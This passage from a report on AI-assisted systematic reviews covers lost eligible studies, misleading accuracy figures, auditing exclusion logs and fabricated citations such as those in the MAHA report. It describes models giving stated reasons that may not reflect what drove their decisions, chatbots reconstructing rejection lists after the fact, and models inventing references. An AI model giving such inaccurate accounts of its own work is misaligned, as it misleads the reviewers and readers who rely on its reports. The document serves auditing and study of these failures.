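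ProtoMA, the team's own workflow, copies the stages of a systematic review, so it is easier to see where it loses papers. GPT-5.4 writes the criteria and several search queries, screens the results in batches of 25, extracts information from the papers it keeps and writes the report. The searches retrieved 79.3% of the eligible papers, and screening passed 49.0% of those. Every paper that passed reached the report, which listed 39.3% of the eligible papers. (These are averages over reviews, so they don't multiply out exactly.) Out of 100 eligible papers, the search missed about 21 and screening rejected about 40.

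To test whether ineligible papers were distracting GPT-5.4, the team moved all the eligible papers to the top of the 200 records. The share of eligible papers it listed went from 48.4% to 48.6%, whereas copying out the first 12 papers in that order would have captured 74.4%. The team then gave GPT-5.4 only the eligible papers, without telling it that they were all eligible, and it listed 48.0%. Eight of the 86 reports listed no studies, but even without those eight the average is only about 53%.

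The eligible-only control is an odd task and may have confused the model. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) compared how two models judged records singly and in batches of 20. In a review where 53% of the records were eligible, batching cut the share that Llama 3.3 70B included by 25 percentage points and the share that GPT-5-mini included by 11, possibly because the models limit how many records they include from each batch. This is weak evidence at most, since it comes from only one review with such a high share of eligible records. Such a limit also can't explain why GPT-5.4 did no better when eligible papers made up about a tenth of the pool.

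Some kinds of study are hard to retrieve. For two of the 86 reviews, the trained search program's top 100 results included fewer than 30% of the eligible papers. One review was about how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programmes, a role that titles seldom mention. The other, on salt intake, combined observational studies, genetic studies and randomised trials, and a query built from PICO elements contains little information about study design.

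### Did the reports reach the published conclusion?

A report can omit half the evidence and still get the answer right if the missing studies resemble the others. Xie and colleagues therefore compared the direction of each report's conclusion (Positive, Negative or Mixed) with that of the published review. The twelve combinations of system and search method they tested matched the review's direction for 44 to 53 of the 86 reviews (51.2% to 61.6%). Random guessing among the three labels would match a third of the time, and always choosing the most common label would do at least that well.

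Listing more of the evidence did not visibly improve the systems' scores for direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the trained search program had the highest recall but tied for the lowest direction score. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is too wide to rank the systems or rule out a modest benefit from better coverage. Some mismatches may be mild, such as "Positive" where the review was "Mixed". Still, even the best system's answer differed from the published direction in nearly four out of ten reviews.

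### Why 95% accuracy can mean half the studies are missing

The same one-pass reports score about 95% on screening accuracy, the share of retrieved records on which the report and the published list agree. To see how, suppose a search returns 200 records, 17 of them eligible, and the system lists 12 papers, nine of them correctly. These figures are close to GPT-5.4's averages.

| | Eligible | Not eligible |
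|---|---|---|
| Listed | 9 | 3 |
| Left out | 8 | 180 |

The system correctly includes 9 of the 17 eligible records and correctly excludes 180 of the 183 ineligible ones. Its accuracy is therefore 94.5%, but its recall is only 53%. A system that excluded all 200 records would find no eligible studies, and its accuracy would still be 91.5%, only three points lower.

Accuracy can rise even when a model lists fewer of the eligible papers. With a plain keyword search, GPT-5.4 listed 42.2% of them and had an accuracy of 96.3%. With the trained search program, it listed 48.4% and its accuracy fell to 95.1%. The keyword search returned fewer eligible papers, so the model had fewer to wrongly omit.

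This problem has occurred in real evaluations. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) reanalysed a test in which a small model, Gemma 7B, screened 4,496 records with 96.17% accuracy but found none of the 172 relevant ones. In a software engineering review with 9,695 records, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant papers. When Madeyski and colleagues instead ranked the models by a measure that counts a missed paper ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the top-ranked model missed 5.8%. Only seven of the 29 evaluations they examined published all four counts shown in the table above, from which a reader could work this out.

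### How much of the loss is real?

The one-pass models saw only titles, years and abstracts, and some eligibility rules can't be checked from an abstract. Human screeners have the same difficulty, but they send doubtful papers on to be read in full, whereas these models had to produce a final list. ProtoMA was at a greater disadvantage because the team cut each abstract to 500 characters at the screening stage. That is about 75 words, which will often end before the results and sometimes before the methods. Its 40% screening loss is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 screens when it can read the whole abstract.

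Models seem to select eligible studies well from full texts, although the evidence is limited. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 read 251 full papers, one at a time, on three orthopaedic topics. It found all nine eligible papers on one topic and 14 of 15 on each of the others. With so few eligible papers, the true recall on any of the topics could be below 70%. GPT-5 had also chosen the 251 papers by screening abstracts, so these counts exclude any eligible papers it rejected at that stage.

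The published lists contain mistakes too. When GPT-5 and the two human reviewers disagreed, a senior author sided with GPT-5 on four papers and with the humans on three. In *MetaSyn*, the title lookup matched only 67.7% of the entries in the test reviews' lists, so some papers counted as wrong may be eligible studies that the lookup missed, and the precision figures are probably a little low. Errors in the lists can hardly explain the low recall, though. For GPT-5.4 to have been right in the eligible-only control, about half the studies in the published reviews would have to be ineligible. But the human replicators described earlier disagreed with the original reviewers on only 13 of 185 articles.

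A more serious objection is that a system writing a report may select some studies rather than list every one it could identify. The prompts called for the included studies and set no limit, yet all three one-pass models stopped at 10 to 13 on average. That number suits the evidence section of a short report, and a model could identify 20 eligible papers and still include only about a dozen. The effect on the reader is much the same, since nothing in the report shows that other eligible studies existed. But if this is the cause, a different instruction might recover many of the missing papers.

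### When the model must judge every record

Studies of screening suggest that it would. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in mid-2025 on 790 records from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks, 93 of them eligible. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both older than GPT-5.4, kept 97% to 99% of the eligible records when given 200 abstracts in one prompt, the same number as in *MetaSyn*.

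The difference was that Fagerberg and colleagues required a table with one row per record, giving a decision and a one-sentence reason. If the table had the wrong number of rows, their program sent the request again, so the models could not silently drop a paper, as a model writing a report can. They could also answer "full-text assessment" when unsure. Some models still did poorly on long lists. GPT-5 failed to return a usable table for 400 records, and GPT-5 mini returned one but kept only 48% of the eligible papers.

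This was one review with clear criteria, and the models may have seen it in training. The researchers also corrected five labels in the reference list after the models had unanimously disagreed with them. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports results for five other reviews, where models screened titles and abstracts using prompts that its researchers had refined to favour recall. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 had a recall of 90% to 100%, while Qwen 2.5 had a recall of 77% to 89%.

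AI systems miss more eligible studies when the inclusion criteria require interpretation. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) needed studies of what people's gaze means to others, a topic many eye-tracking papers don't address. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records. It kept 82.6% of the eligible ones when it received the records in files of about 100, but 66.8% when it received them all at once. The lead reviewer, working alone, kept 82.9%, and four trained students who divided the records among themselves kept 82.3%.

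All these figures somewhat overstate how well the screeners did. The lead reviewer checked the full text only if at least one of four screeners (herself, the student team, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3) had kept the record, so an eligible paper that all four rejected would not have counted as a miss.

GPT-5.4 thus kept about 83% of the eligible papers in this test and listed 48% in *MetaSyn*. Part of the gap comes from how cautious the model had to be about excluding papers. Figalová and colleagues told it to mark unclear records for full-text reading, and it kept 493 records to capture 261 of the 316 eligible ones. In *MetaSyn* it listed about ten papers where about 17 eligible ones were available. ProtoMA required a decision on each record and still rejected half the eligible papers it had retrieved, so that requirement is not enough by itself. But ProtoMA worked from truncated abstracts, and the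 papers it passed went into the report with no later reading to catch mistakes. The studies also differ in topic and prompt, so they can't show how much each factor matters.

The wording of the task also matters. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) had 22 freely downloadable models screen abstracts for a review of automated reviewing. When told to explicitly check the inclusion and exclusion criteria, the models scored 28.8% higher on a measure that combines recall and precision but gives recall more weight. In *MetaSyn*, by contrast, GPT-5.4 listed nearly as many eligible papers when it wrote its own criteria as when it received the published ones (47.4% against 48.4%). Criteria may help mainly when a model applies them to one record at a time.

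### Combining several models

AI systems differ in which eligible papers they leave out. In *MetaSyn*, none of the twelve set-ups listed more than 51.2% of the eligible papers, but together they listed 75.7%. Several research groups have therefore had more than one model screen the same records.

Two models together can miss fewer eligible studies than either one alone, or more, depending on how their answers are combined. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models on 119,695 records from the searches of 23 Cochrane reviews. Alone, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 75.6% of the eligible records and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 82.3%. Keeping a record if either model accepted it raised the share to 88.9%, while requiring both to accept it lowered the share to 69.0%. For comparison, the paper cites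 earlier estimates of 87% for one human screener and 97% for two.

Four of the pairs reached 100%, but all four included GPT-3.5 with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, and GPT-3.5 reached 100% on its own with that prompt. Only about four in a thousand records that these pairs kept were eligible.

Zabaleta and Lin got a better trade-off by letting several models vote. Their preferred combination found every eligible record in a test sample, with a precision of 27.5%, and would cut human reading by about 90%. Accepting a recall of 98% raised precision to 41.1%. However, they chose their preferred combination because it missed nothing in that sample, which came from 2,000 hand-labelled records that included only 52 eligible ones. They then applied it to the remaining 40,981 records and reread 500 of the 36,816 it rejected. Two were eligible, which suggests that it missed roughly 150,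 compared with the 1,819 that the review found.

A more cautious scheme accepts a decision only when three models agree and leaves the other records to people. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) reports that models from 2024 and earlier agreed on about four in five records. Among the eligible papers on which they agreed, the models kept 98% and 99% in the study's own two datasets, but 85% and 88% in two of the four older datasets it reanalysed. In those two older datasets, the models had unanimously rejected more than a tenth of the eligible papers on which they agreed, and under this scheme nobody would have checked those rejections.

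Running one model twice keeps fewer eligible papers than combining two different screeners. When Figalová and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.4 screening with the same files and prompt, its recall barely changed, but 29 eligible papers passed in only one of the two runs. Together, the two runs kept 87.3% of the eligible papers. The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 together kept 97.2%, and the lead reviewer and the student team kept 98.1%, but each pair also sent about a hundred more records to full-text reading than the two GPT-5.4 runs.

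## How to audit the studies an AI left out

The recall figures so far come from questions that already had a complete list of eligible papers. For a new question, an auditor has to use the records the system rejected to estimate how many eligible papers it missed.

In a hypothetical case, a system screens 10,000 records on a disputed treatment, keeps 300 and excludes 9,700. Two reviewers read the 300 and find 250 relevant. Precision is therefore 83%, but recall depends on how many relevant studies are among the 9,700.

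### What the exclusion log must contain

The auditor works from an exclusion log, which lists every study the system rejected, the stage at which it was rejected and the stated reason. Each of the 10,000 records should appear exactly once, either in the log or among the kept papers. Each log entry needs an identifier such as a DOI, the text the model read (a full abstract or a truncated one), the criterion it applied and, if the system gives one, a confidence level. The auditor also needs the search strings, the eligibility criteria, the prompt, the model version and the date.

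Some reviews already publish most of this. For each of the 5,923 records it screened for *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, Claude Sonnet 4 returned a decision, a confidence level, the criteria met and its reasoning. The published database also includes the human decisions. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to screen research on the heat that cities give off, and archived every prompt version and output. They treat the archived output as the definitive record because a hosted model may answer the same request differently next time. The same limit applies to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, a review of security datasets by Nong, Du and colleagues (2026). Readers can inspect each of the model's screening decisions but can't rerun them, so any decision that wasn't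 logged at the time would be lost.

The log should also separate papers that failed the criteria from papers that nobody could open. *Neuronal-surface antibodies are uncommon in patients with a final diagnosis* had to move one report from "excluded" to "not retrieved" when reconciling its log. *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes* (Lee and Kim, 2026) dropped ten papers that had passed its abstract check, because they had no free full text. If a log lists such papers as "ineligible", the auditor will think they were judged irrelevant when they were actually behind a paywall.

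Elicit advertises that its systematic-review product records a reason and a supporting quotation for every screening decision. Users of general chatbots can ask, before the work starts, for a table with one row for each record screened. If they ask for a list of rejected studies only after the report is finished, the chatbot may reconstruct the list instead of reporting the decisions it made during screening.

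### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the 9,700 exclusions at random, reads them and finds no mistakes. Each missed study had a 300/9,700 chance of landing in the sample, about 3.1%, so it had a 96.9% chance of escaping. If the system missed K studies, the chance that all of them escaped is roughly

(1 − 300/9,700)^K

If the AI missed 20 studies, there is a 53% chance that the auditor's sample will contain none of them. That chance falls to 5% only when the AI has missed about 95. A clean sample therefore lets the auditor rule out, with 95% confidence, a number of missed studies much above 95, but not a smaller number. If the AI found 250 relevant studies, its recall could be as low as 250/(250 + 95), or 72%.

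You can get nearly the same answer by multiplying the number of exclusions by three and dividing by the number checked, which gives 97 here. Even a 1% error rate among the 9,700 exclusions would mean a lot of missed studies when the system kept only 250 relevant ones.

To show that recall is at least 95%, the auditor has to rule out 14 or more missed studies, since 250/264 is just under 95%. Solving (1 − n/9,700)^14 = 0.05 gives a sample of about 1,870 records, none of which can be a missed study. At 20 seconds a record, checking them takes more than ten hours, compared with 100 minutes for the original 300.

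*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives the exact form of this test. It uses the hypergeometric distribution because the auditor never draws the same record twice. For the invented audit, using the exact test changes the answers by one or two.

Several reviews that used AI for screening have checked a sample of the studies it excluded, but few of these samples were large enough to support a claim of high recall. *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review* (Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues, 2025) screened studies of opioid policy. *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia* used Claude for a first pass, and Lee and Kim used Claude Sonnet 5. The fifth column gives the result of the exact test for each sample, taking into account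 any errors the auditors found.

| Review | Excluded by the model | Checked | Errors | Missed studies not ruled out | Studies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid policy | 41,742 | 100 | 0 | about 1,230 | 608 |
| Antipsychotics | 663 | 66 | 0 | 27 | 24 at most |
| Glucose monitoring, main search | 339 | 100 | 2 | 18 | 44 |
| Glucose monitoring, extra searches | 221 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

These are upper limits, and the reviews may have missed far fewer. But in the first two rows, the sample can't rule out that the model lost more studies than it kept. Rubinstein and colleagues had decided in advance that a false exclusion rate of 10% would be adequate, which would have meant losing about 4,200 articles, nearly seven times the number they kept. They acknowledge that their error rate may be less acceptable for a meta-analysis that needs every eligible study.

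The auditor makes mistakes too. In Lee and Kim's main search, the human re-screeners also missed one of the two wrongly excluded papers at first and caught it only on a second look. If the auditor in the invented case recognises five out of six relevant studies, about as many as a single human screener, finding none in a sample of 300 can't rule out 115 missed studies, which would put recall at 68%.

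Repeating the check until it succeeds also makes it less reliable. In legal document review, teams commonly draw a sample of unread documents, accept the result if none is relevant, and otherwise retrain the software and try again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that this makes stopping on a lucky sample more likely. The same applies to rewriting a prompt after every failed check. If the system misses 95 studies and the rewriting changes nothing, each sample has a 5% chance of being clean, but five attempts give a 23% chance of at least one clean sample. The auditor should settle the prompt first and test it once on a fresh sample.

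No single sample size suits every review. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among legal teams on samples of 2,399 documents, a number that comes from a standard margin-of-error calculation. If a million documents remain unread and a sample of that size contains no relevant ones, the unread documents could still include about 1,250 that are relevant.

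### Doubtful cases and stopping rules

If the system records its confidence, the auditor can check a larger share of the doubtful exclusions. Suppose 700 of the 9,700 exclusions have low or medium confidence. The auditor reads 150 of these and 150 of the other 9,000, and finds six errors in the doubtful group and none in the confident one. Each error in the doubtful group represents 700/150 records, so that group probably contains about 28 missed studies. (Treating all 300 records as a single random sample would wrongly give 194 for the whole log.) However, finding no errors in 150 confident exclusions doesn't rule out 178 missed studies among the 9,000. Sampling doubtful exclusions more heavily finds more missed studies for the same effort, but it leaves more uncertainty about the rest unless the auditor also reads plenty of confident exclusions.

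Li and colleagues did this in 2026. They first had Claude rescreen its 2,497 medium- and high-confidence rejections, which recovered 25 papers. From the 2,343 records it rejected again, they sampled 90 high-confidence and 60 medium-confidence ones. None of the 90 was relevant. Nine of the 60 looked doubtful, but none proved relevant on full reading. The team still went through all the remaining medium-confidence rejections and recovered another 12 papers that the sample had missed.

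The team accepted the high-confidence rejections without further review, citing an upper limit of about 4% on the error rate. That group had at most 2,283 records, so a 4% error rate would mean up to about 90 wrongly rejected papers. The final collection had 577.

Software can also rank the records by predicted relevance while a person reads from the top. The person then needs a stopping rule, and one rule of thumb is to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row. When Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated this rule on data from past reviews, it missed a 95% recall target in 39% of runs. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports that recall was 53% or lower in the worst 5% of runs on some datasets.

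The statistical alternative is to switch at some point from the ranked list to a random sample of the unread records. After each record, the software calculates how likely it would be to find so few relevant ones if recall were still below the target, and the reader stops when that probability drops below 5%. This rule missed the target in 3.3% of runs and saved an average of 15% of the reading, compared with 41% for the rule of thumb. Savings are smallest when relevant papers are rare. In a software engineering dataset with 47 relevant papers among 5,999, the ranking had found 45 with 5,029 records left. To confirm 95% recall, the reader would have had to rule out that three or more relevant papers remained, which takes about 3,200 checks even if none of them finds a relevant paper.

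Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested their rule with older software that learns from human decisions as it goes. The random-sample test doesn't depend on how the ranking was made, so it should work equally well on a language model's exclusions. Few reviews report enough for readers to judge their stopping rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published syntheses in which software had excluded records without human review, and 57 of them gave no stopping criterion. Callaghan and colleagues want reviewers to state a target recall and a confidence level, and to avoid rules with a setting, such as the 50 in a row, that nobody can choose well without already knowing the answer.

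### Papers that each side names in advance

To check whether the system loses more relevant studies from one side of a dispute, the auditor can ask experts on each side to name, before the run, ten papers that a fair synthesis must include. The lists should stay hidden from whoever writes the prompt. Afterwards, the auditor traces each paper through the log to see whether the search missed it, screening rejected it or the report left it out. This is a better check for imbalance than a random sample of exclusions, which contains few relevant studies.

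A list of ten papers from each side can reveal only large imbalances. If the system keeps nine of one side's papers and five of the other's, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. With ten against five, it would do so about one time in thirty. Every omitted paper is still worth checking individually, because experts on both sides can read it and say whether it meets the criteria.

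A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If ten papers were a random sample of everything relevant and the AI included all ten, we could be 95% confident that its recall was at least 74%. To be equally confident that recall was at least 95%, we would need 59 out of 59. But experts tend to name well-known papers, which are easier to find. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) describes a method called Target that avoids this bias. The reviewer finds a few relevant documents by random sampling, then reads down a ranked list until all of them have appeared. With only three such documents, average recall was 99.9% across 135 questions about diagnostic tests, though the reviewer had to read half the collection. An auditor can get part of this benefit by drawing papers at random from the reference lists of each side's reviews.

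The Spanish plume and *MetaSyn* tests were in effect large known-study tests of AI systems, with a complete reference list for each question. When no complete list exists, an auditor can use short lists from rival experts, but this method has not had the same testing.

### Comparing two searches

Sampling the log can't reveal studies that the search never retrieved. To estimate those, the auditor needs a second search. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, called capture-recapture: they mark and release a first catch, then see how many marked animals turn up in the second. If one search finds n1 relevant studies, the other finds n2, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

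N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the system kept 250 relevant studies, and a librarian's search finds 200, including 160 of those 250. The system therefore found 80% of the librarian's studies. If it also found 80% of all relevant studies, the total is 250/0.8, or about 312. The two searches together found 290, so about 22 are missing from both.

This works only if the second search is as likely to find a paper the first one missed as a paper it found. Paywalls break that assumption. If neither search can open some journals, 100 more relevant studies in those journals would leave n1, n2 and m unchanged, so the estimate would still be 312 when the true total was 412. If both searches tend to find famous papers or use the same search terms, the estimate will also be too low, because the overlap will be too large.

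The Spanish plume test shows how large this error can be. Codex without the login found 42 papers and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. Together they found at most 57 different papers, so both must have found at least 25 of the same ones. The formula then gives a total of at most 67, but the human reviewers' list had 102.

You can compare screening decisions in the same way. Figalová and colleagues knew of 316 eligible papers among the records that GPT-5.4 and several people had screened. Their published percentages imply the following estimates.

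| Pair of screeners | Kept by the first | Kept by the second | Kept by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 261 | 262 | 247 | 277 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 262 | 261 | 216 | 317 |
| Lead reviewer and student team | 262 | 260 | 212 | 321 |

Two runs of the same model agree on nearly everything, including their mistakes, so the formula estimates that they missed almost nothing, when in fact they missed 40 papers. Pairing a person with the model gives an estimate very close to the known total. That match is partly an artefact, because nobody checked the full text of the 209 records that all four original screening methods had rejected. A later run of GPT-5.4, which screened records in batches of ten, kept 13 of those 209. The reviewers could rule out 11 of the 13 from their abstracts, but not the other two.

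The second search should therefore differ substantially from the first. Lee and Kim reran their PubMed search in Europe PMC, which draws on many of the same records, and found no additional eligible studies. Scopus, which matches a different set of keywords, added four. Li and colleagues followed reference lists by hand, since older papers often used other words for waste heat, and added 47 papers that their database search had missed or their screening had rejected. For a paywalled literature, the most useful second search is one by someone with a library login.

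### Do the lost studies have different results?

Losing a few studies that all disagree with the rest biases a pooled estimate, while losing a quarter of the studies at random only makes it less precise. The auditor should therefore extract the results of every wrongly excluded study and compare them with those of the kept studies. Suppose a longer check of the 9,700 turns up 20 wrongly excluded studies, and 12 of them found no effect, compared with 30% of the kept studies. If exclusion had nothing to do with the results, 12 or more of the 20 would have found no effect in only about one audit in 200.

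Such a pattern can arise even without a bias in the model against null results. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) notes that negative findings are less likely to appear in titles, abstracts and keywords. If a trial measured five outcomes but its abstract mentions only the two that improved, a model screening abstracts for one of the other three would reject the trial because it appears irrelevant. The remedy in that case is to screen full texts.

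A reversed-result test shows whether a study's finding affects the model's decision to include it. The auditor takes an abstract, changes "reduced relapse" to "did not reduce relapse", edits the numbers and conclusion to match, and leaves the patients, treatment, comparison and design alone. Eligibility criteria rarely mention the direction of the result, so the model should make the same decision on both versions. Suppose it does so for 86 of 100 abstracts, but keeps only the positive version for 12 and only the null version for two. If direction didn't matter, a split at least that uneven would arise about one time in 80. The auditor should run each version several times, because a model can change its decision even when the text is identical.

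An auditor could delete the results from each abstract before screening, although this may also delete the only mention of which outcomes the study measured. The idea comes from experiments on human reviewers. Discover magazine recounts one at a psychology journal in 1982 and another at a medical journal in 2010, and both found a large bias in favour of significant results. Some journals have tried to prevent this bias by hiding the results from referees. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* announced a pilot at *BMC Psychology* in which referees judged the rationale and methods before they saw any findings.

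AI researchers have built similar pairs, mostly to study beliefs and ratings rather than eligibility. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reverses the direction of effect in short study descriptions and measures how consistently a model combines the two versions. *MedMeta* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model reverse a meta-analysis's conclusion while keeping its description of the methods. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) uses two versions of the abstract for each of 30 cancer trials whose main results were not significant, one that oversells the treatment and one that doesn't. An auditor could run both versions through screening to see whether promotional wording makes a paper more likely to be included.

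A detail that should be irrelevant can affect a model's judgment. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), language models rated the same papers under different author affiliations. The version from the higher-ranked institution got the better rating in 64.5% to 94.2% of comparisons, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model. The effect on screening may be smaller, because applying a list of criteria leaves less room for taste than rating a paper in peer review.

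These tests work only if nothing else changes between versions. *CITECHOICE* (2026), which tested how a document's presentation affects whether GPT-5.4 cites it, replayed a saved search with live access switched off. Before each of its 452 trials, a program compared the altered record with the original and stopped the trial if any other field differed. Auditors can use the same check, but they should also read the reversed abstracts, since a reversal may make no medical sense or contradict the paper's title. A model may also recognise a famous trial whose real result was in its training data.

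### Why the stated reason may not be what moved the model

A model can write a convincing reason for a wrong decision, so reading the reasons in the log is not a reliable substitute for these experiments, even if it seems quicker. In a preliminary test by Rubinstein and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly excluded one of the 150 sampled articles, and the team found its justification reasonable. Their prompt asked for the decision first, then a confidence level, then the reasons. Because GPT-4 produces its answer in order, the written reasons could not have influenced the decision.

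Asking for the reasoning first doesn't fully solve this. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) measured what models believed after reading a set of documents, both before and after they wrote out their reasoning. The two were highly correlated, and the paper concludes that the reasoning often rationalises a belief the model has already formed. But they would also be highly correlated if the first judgment was usually sound, so this evidence is only suggestive. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found that researchers could recover how strong the evidence for a medical claim was from a model's internal activity, but not from the grade the model wrote down. A model's written assessment can evidently omit information that the model has processed. Neither paper examined the reasons models give for excluding studies, so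 how often those reasons are unfaithful remains uncertain.

The auditor can test a logged reason for excluding a study by changing the fact it is based on. If the log lists short follow-up as the reason for excluding a trial, the auditor lengthens the follow-up in the abstract and runs the screening again. If the model now keeps the paper, the follow-up mattered. If the model still rejects it, something else was enough to exclude it, and that reason may be missing from the log.

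Stated reasons still help the auditor decide where to look. The auditor can sort the 9,700 exclusions by criterion and sample more heavily from those made under the vaguest criteria. In Lee and Kim's review, one criterion ruled out studies that used a glucose monitor only as a secondary measure for an unrelated purpose. The two human reviewers cited it for 14 of their 30 exclusions at the eligibility stage, and they also misapplied it when they re-screened the paper they later reinstated. If most of the studies rejected under such a criterion come from one side of the dispute, the experts should settle what it means before anyone reruns the system.

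### Restoring the excluded studies

Once the auditor has a set of wrongly excluded studies, the most direct check is to see whether including them changes the answer. If the system pooled numbers, the auditor adds the missing results and recalculates, as with study C in the three-study example. If it weighed the studies in words, the auditor has to rerun the synthesis with the same prompt, several times with the restored studies and several times without, because verdicts may vary from run to run.

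The order of the papers matters in these reruns. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* finds that models hold on to their prior belief more when the supporting documents come first. Restored studies may count for less than they should if the auditor adds them at the end, so the whole set is better shuffled each time. The same paper finds that paraphrases of one document can persuade a model almost as well as separate documents do, so before restoring a study, the auditor should check that it isn't a second report of a trial already in the synthesis.

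The auditor can also allow for studies that nobody has found. Suppose the 250 kept studies are of equal size and show an average benefit of 0.20. If there really are 95 missing studies, the most that the clean sample couldn't rule out, and they average zero, the overall benefit falls to 0.14. For the benefit to disappear, those 95 would have to average −0.53, a substantial harm. So the conclusion that the treatment helps would be fairly safe, but the size of the benefit would not. The auditor needs to check the grade of certainty separately, because leaving out trials of the hay fever spray mometasone would have raised the grade while barely changing the estimate.

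A review's conclusions often hold even when many relevant studies are missing. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* had earlier examined how much missed studies change a pooled estimate. In 2026 Fletcher and Stevenson tested a rule that stops the search as soon as the confidence interval for a diagnostic test's accuracy lies entirely on one side of a chosen threshold. For the rate of false positives, the rule found 31% of the relevant studies on average, yet its yes-or-no answer agreed with the full evidence for 97% of the 135 questions. For the share of true cases detected, it found 42% of the studies on average, and its answer agreed for 93% of the questions.

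A disputed literature is a harder case. The software in that test ranked papers by relevance, so it had no particular tendency to miss those with unwelcome results. The rule also stopped only when the evidence was already clear. It never stopped for 10% of the questions about false positives and 22% of those about detected cases, so the reviewer would have had to read the whole collection. When competent researchers disagree, the pooled estimate is likely to be near the threshold that divides them, and adding back a few omitted studies can move it to the other side.

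## Invented and unsupported references

In May 2025 the US government published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report, an account of chronic illness in American children with more than 500 citations. A week later, the news outlet NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. One was a study of anxiety in adolescents, supposedly by the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes and colleagues in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Keyes works on the subject but told NOTUS that the paper wasn't real. The link in the citation led nowhere, and the journal issue it named contained no such article.

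Someone almost certainly used AI to compile part of the reference list. The Washington Post found "oaicite", a marker of OpenAI's software, in some of the web addresses (*White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, carried by the Daily Herald). But at least one marker was in a link to a New York Times story on baby formula, so the markers don't prove that AI made up the missing studies. AI researchers consulted by reporters thought that was the likely explanation. When asked about AI use, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred the question to the Department of Health and Human Services. The department did not reply to Tuquero (2025), who wrote *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

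Leavitt blamed "formatting issues", and the department said that the report's substance remained the same. The White House replaced all seven references, and NOTUS soon counted at least 18 changed citations. Tuquero wrote that the replacements for the invented studies backed the report's findings, but some researchers cited in the new version told NOTUS that their work did not.

### Five checks on a citation

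The MAHA report contained both invented references, which cite publications that don't exist, and unsupported citations, which cite real sources that don't support the claim. A reader can look for both by doing five checks in order.

| Check | How to make it | A failure in the MAHA report |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Search for the exact title and look in the journal issue | A study of asthma drugs that no journal published |
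| The link works | Open it and see whether it leads to the cited work | At least 21 dead links |
| The source is on the topic | Read the title and abstract | A review of antidepressants, cited on psychotherapy |
| It supports the sentence | Read the relevant passage | An overview of treatment in adults, cited on children |
| It fairly represents the field | Compare it with the other studies | One study from Texas, cited on national prescribing |

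The last two failures came from corrections. The original report claimed that psychotherapy works better than medication in children, citing a review that hadn't included psychotherapy. The revised version cited an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who pointed out that it was about adults. The asthma citation improved more, as the White House replaced the invented study with a real one by the same lead author, Harold Farber, who had found overprescribing in one Texas insurance programme between 2011 and 2015. Farber objected that nobody could generalise from that to the whole country, where doctors prescribe too little as well as too much.

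A program can largely handle the first two checks, but the next two require reading, and the last requires some knowledge of the literature. In a disputed field, a one-sided synthesis can pass the first four checks on every citation, because each side has real studies supporting it. The reader needs both the reference list and the exclusion log for the fifth check.

### How a model comes to invent a reference

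A language model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting one likely word after another. From the many references in its training data, it learns the format, which subjects particular researchers work on and which words are common in their titles. If it has memorised the right paper, this process reproduces a real reference. Otherwise the model still produces authors, a title, a journal and a DOI, without checking whether the paper exists.

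In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, an investigation for *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a reference to an article that doesn't exist. The three listed authors are real and have published together, and the first has worked on the subject in the title. The volume number fits the year, the page range is plausible, and the DOI starts like those of other papers in the cited journal. Naddaf and Quill also describe a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental-health disorders, with 176 references in all. Nearly 20% of the references were invented, and 45% of the real ones contained errors, often a wrong DOI.

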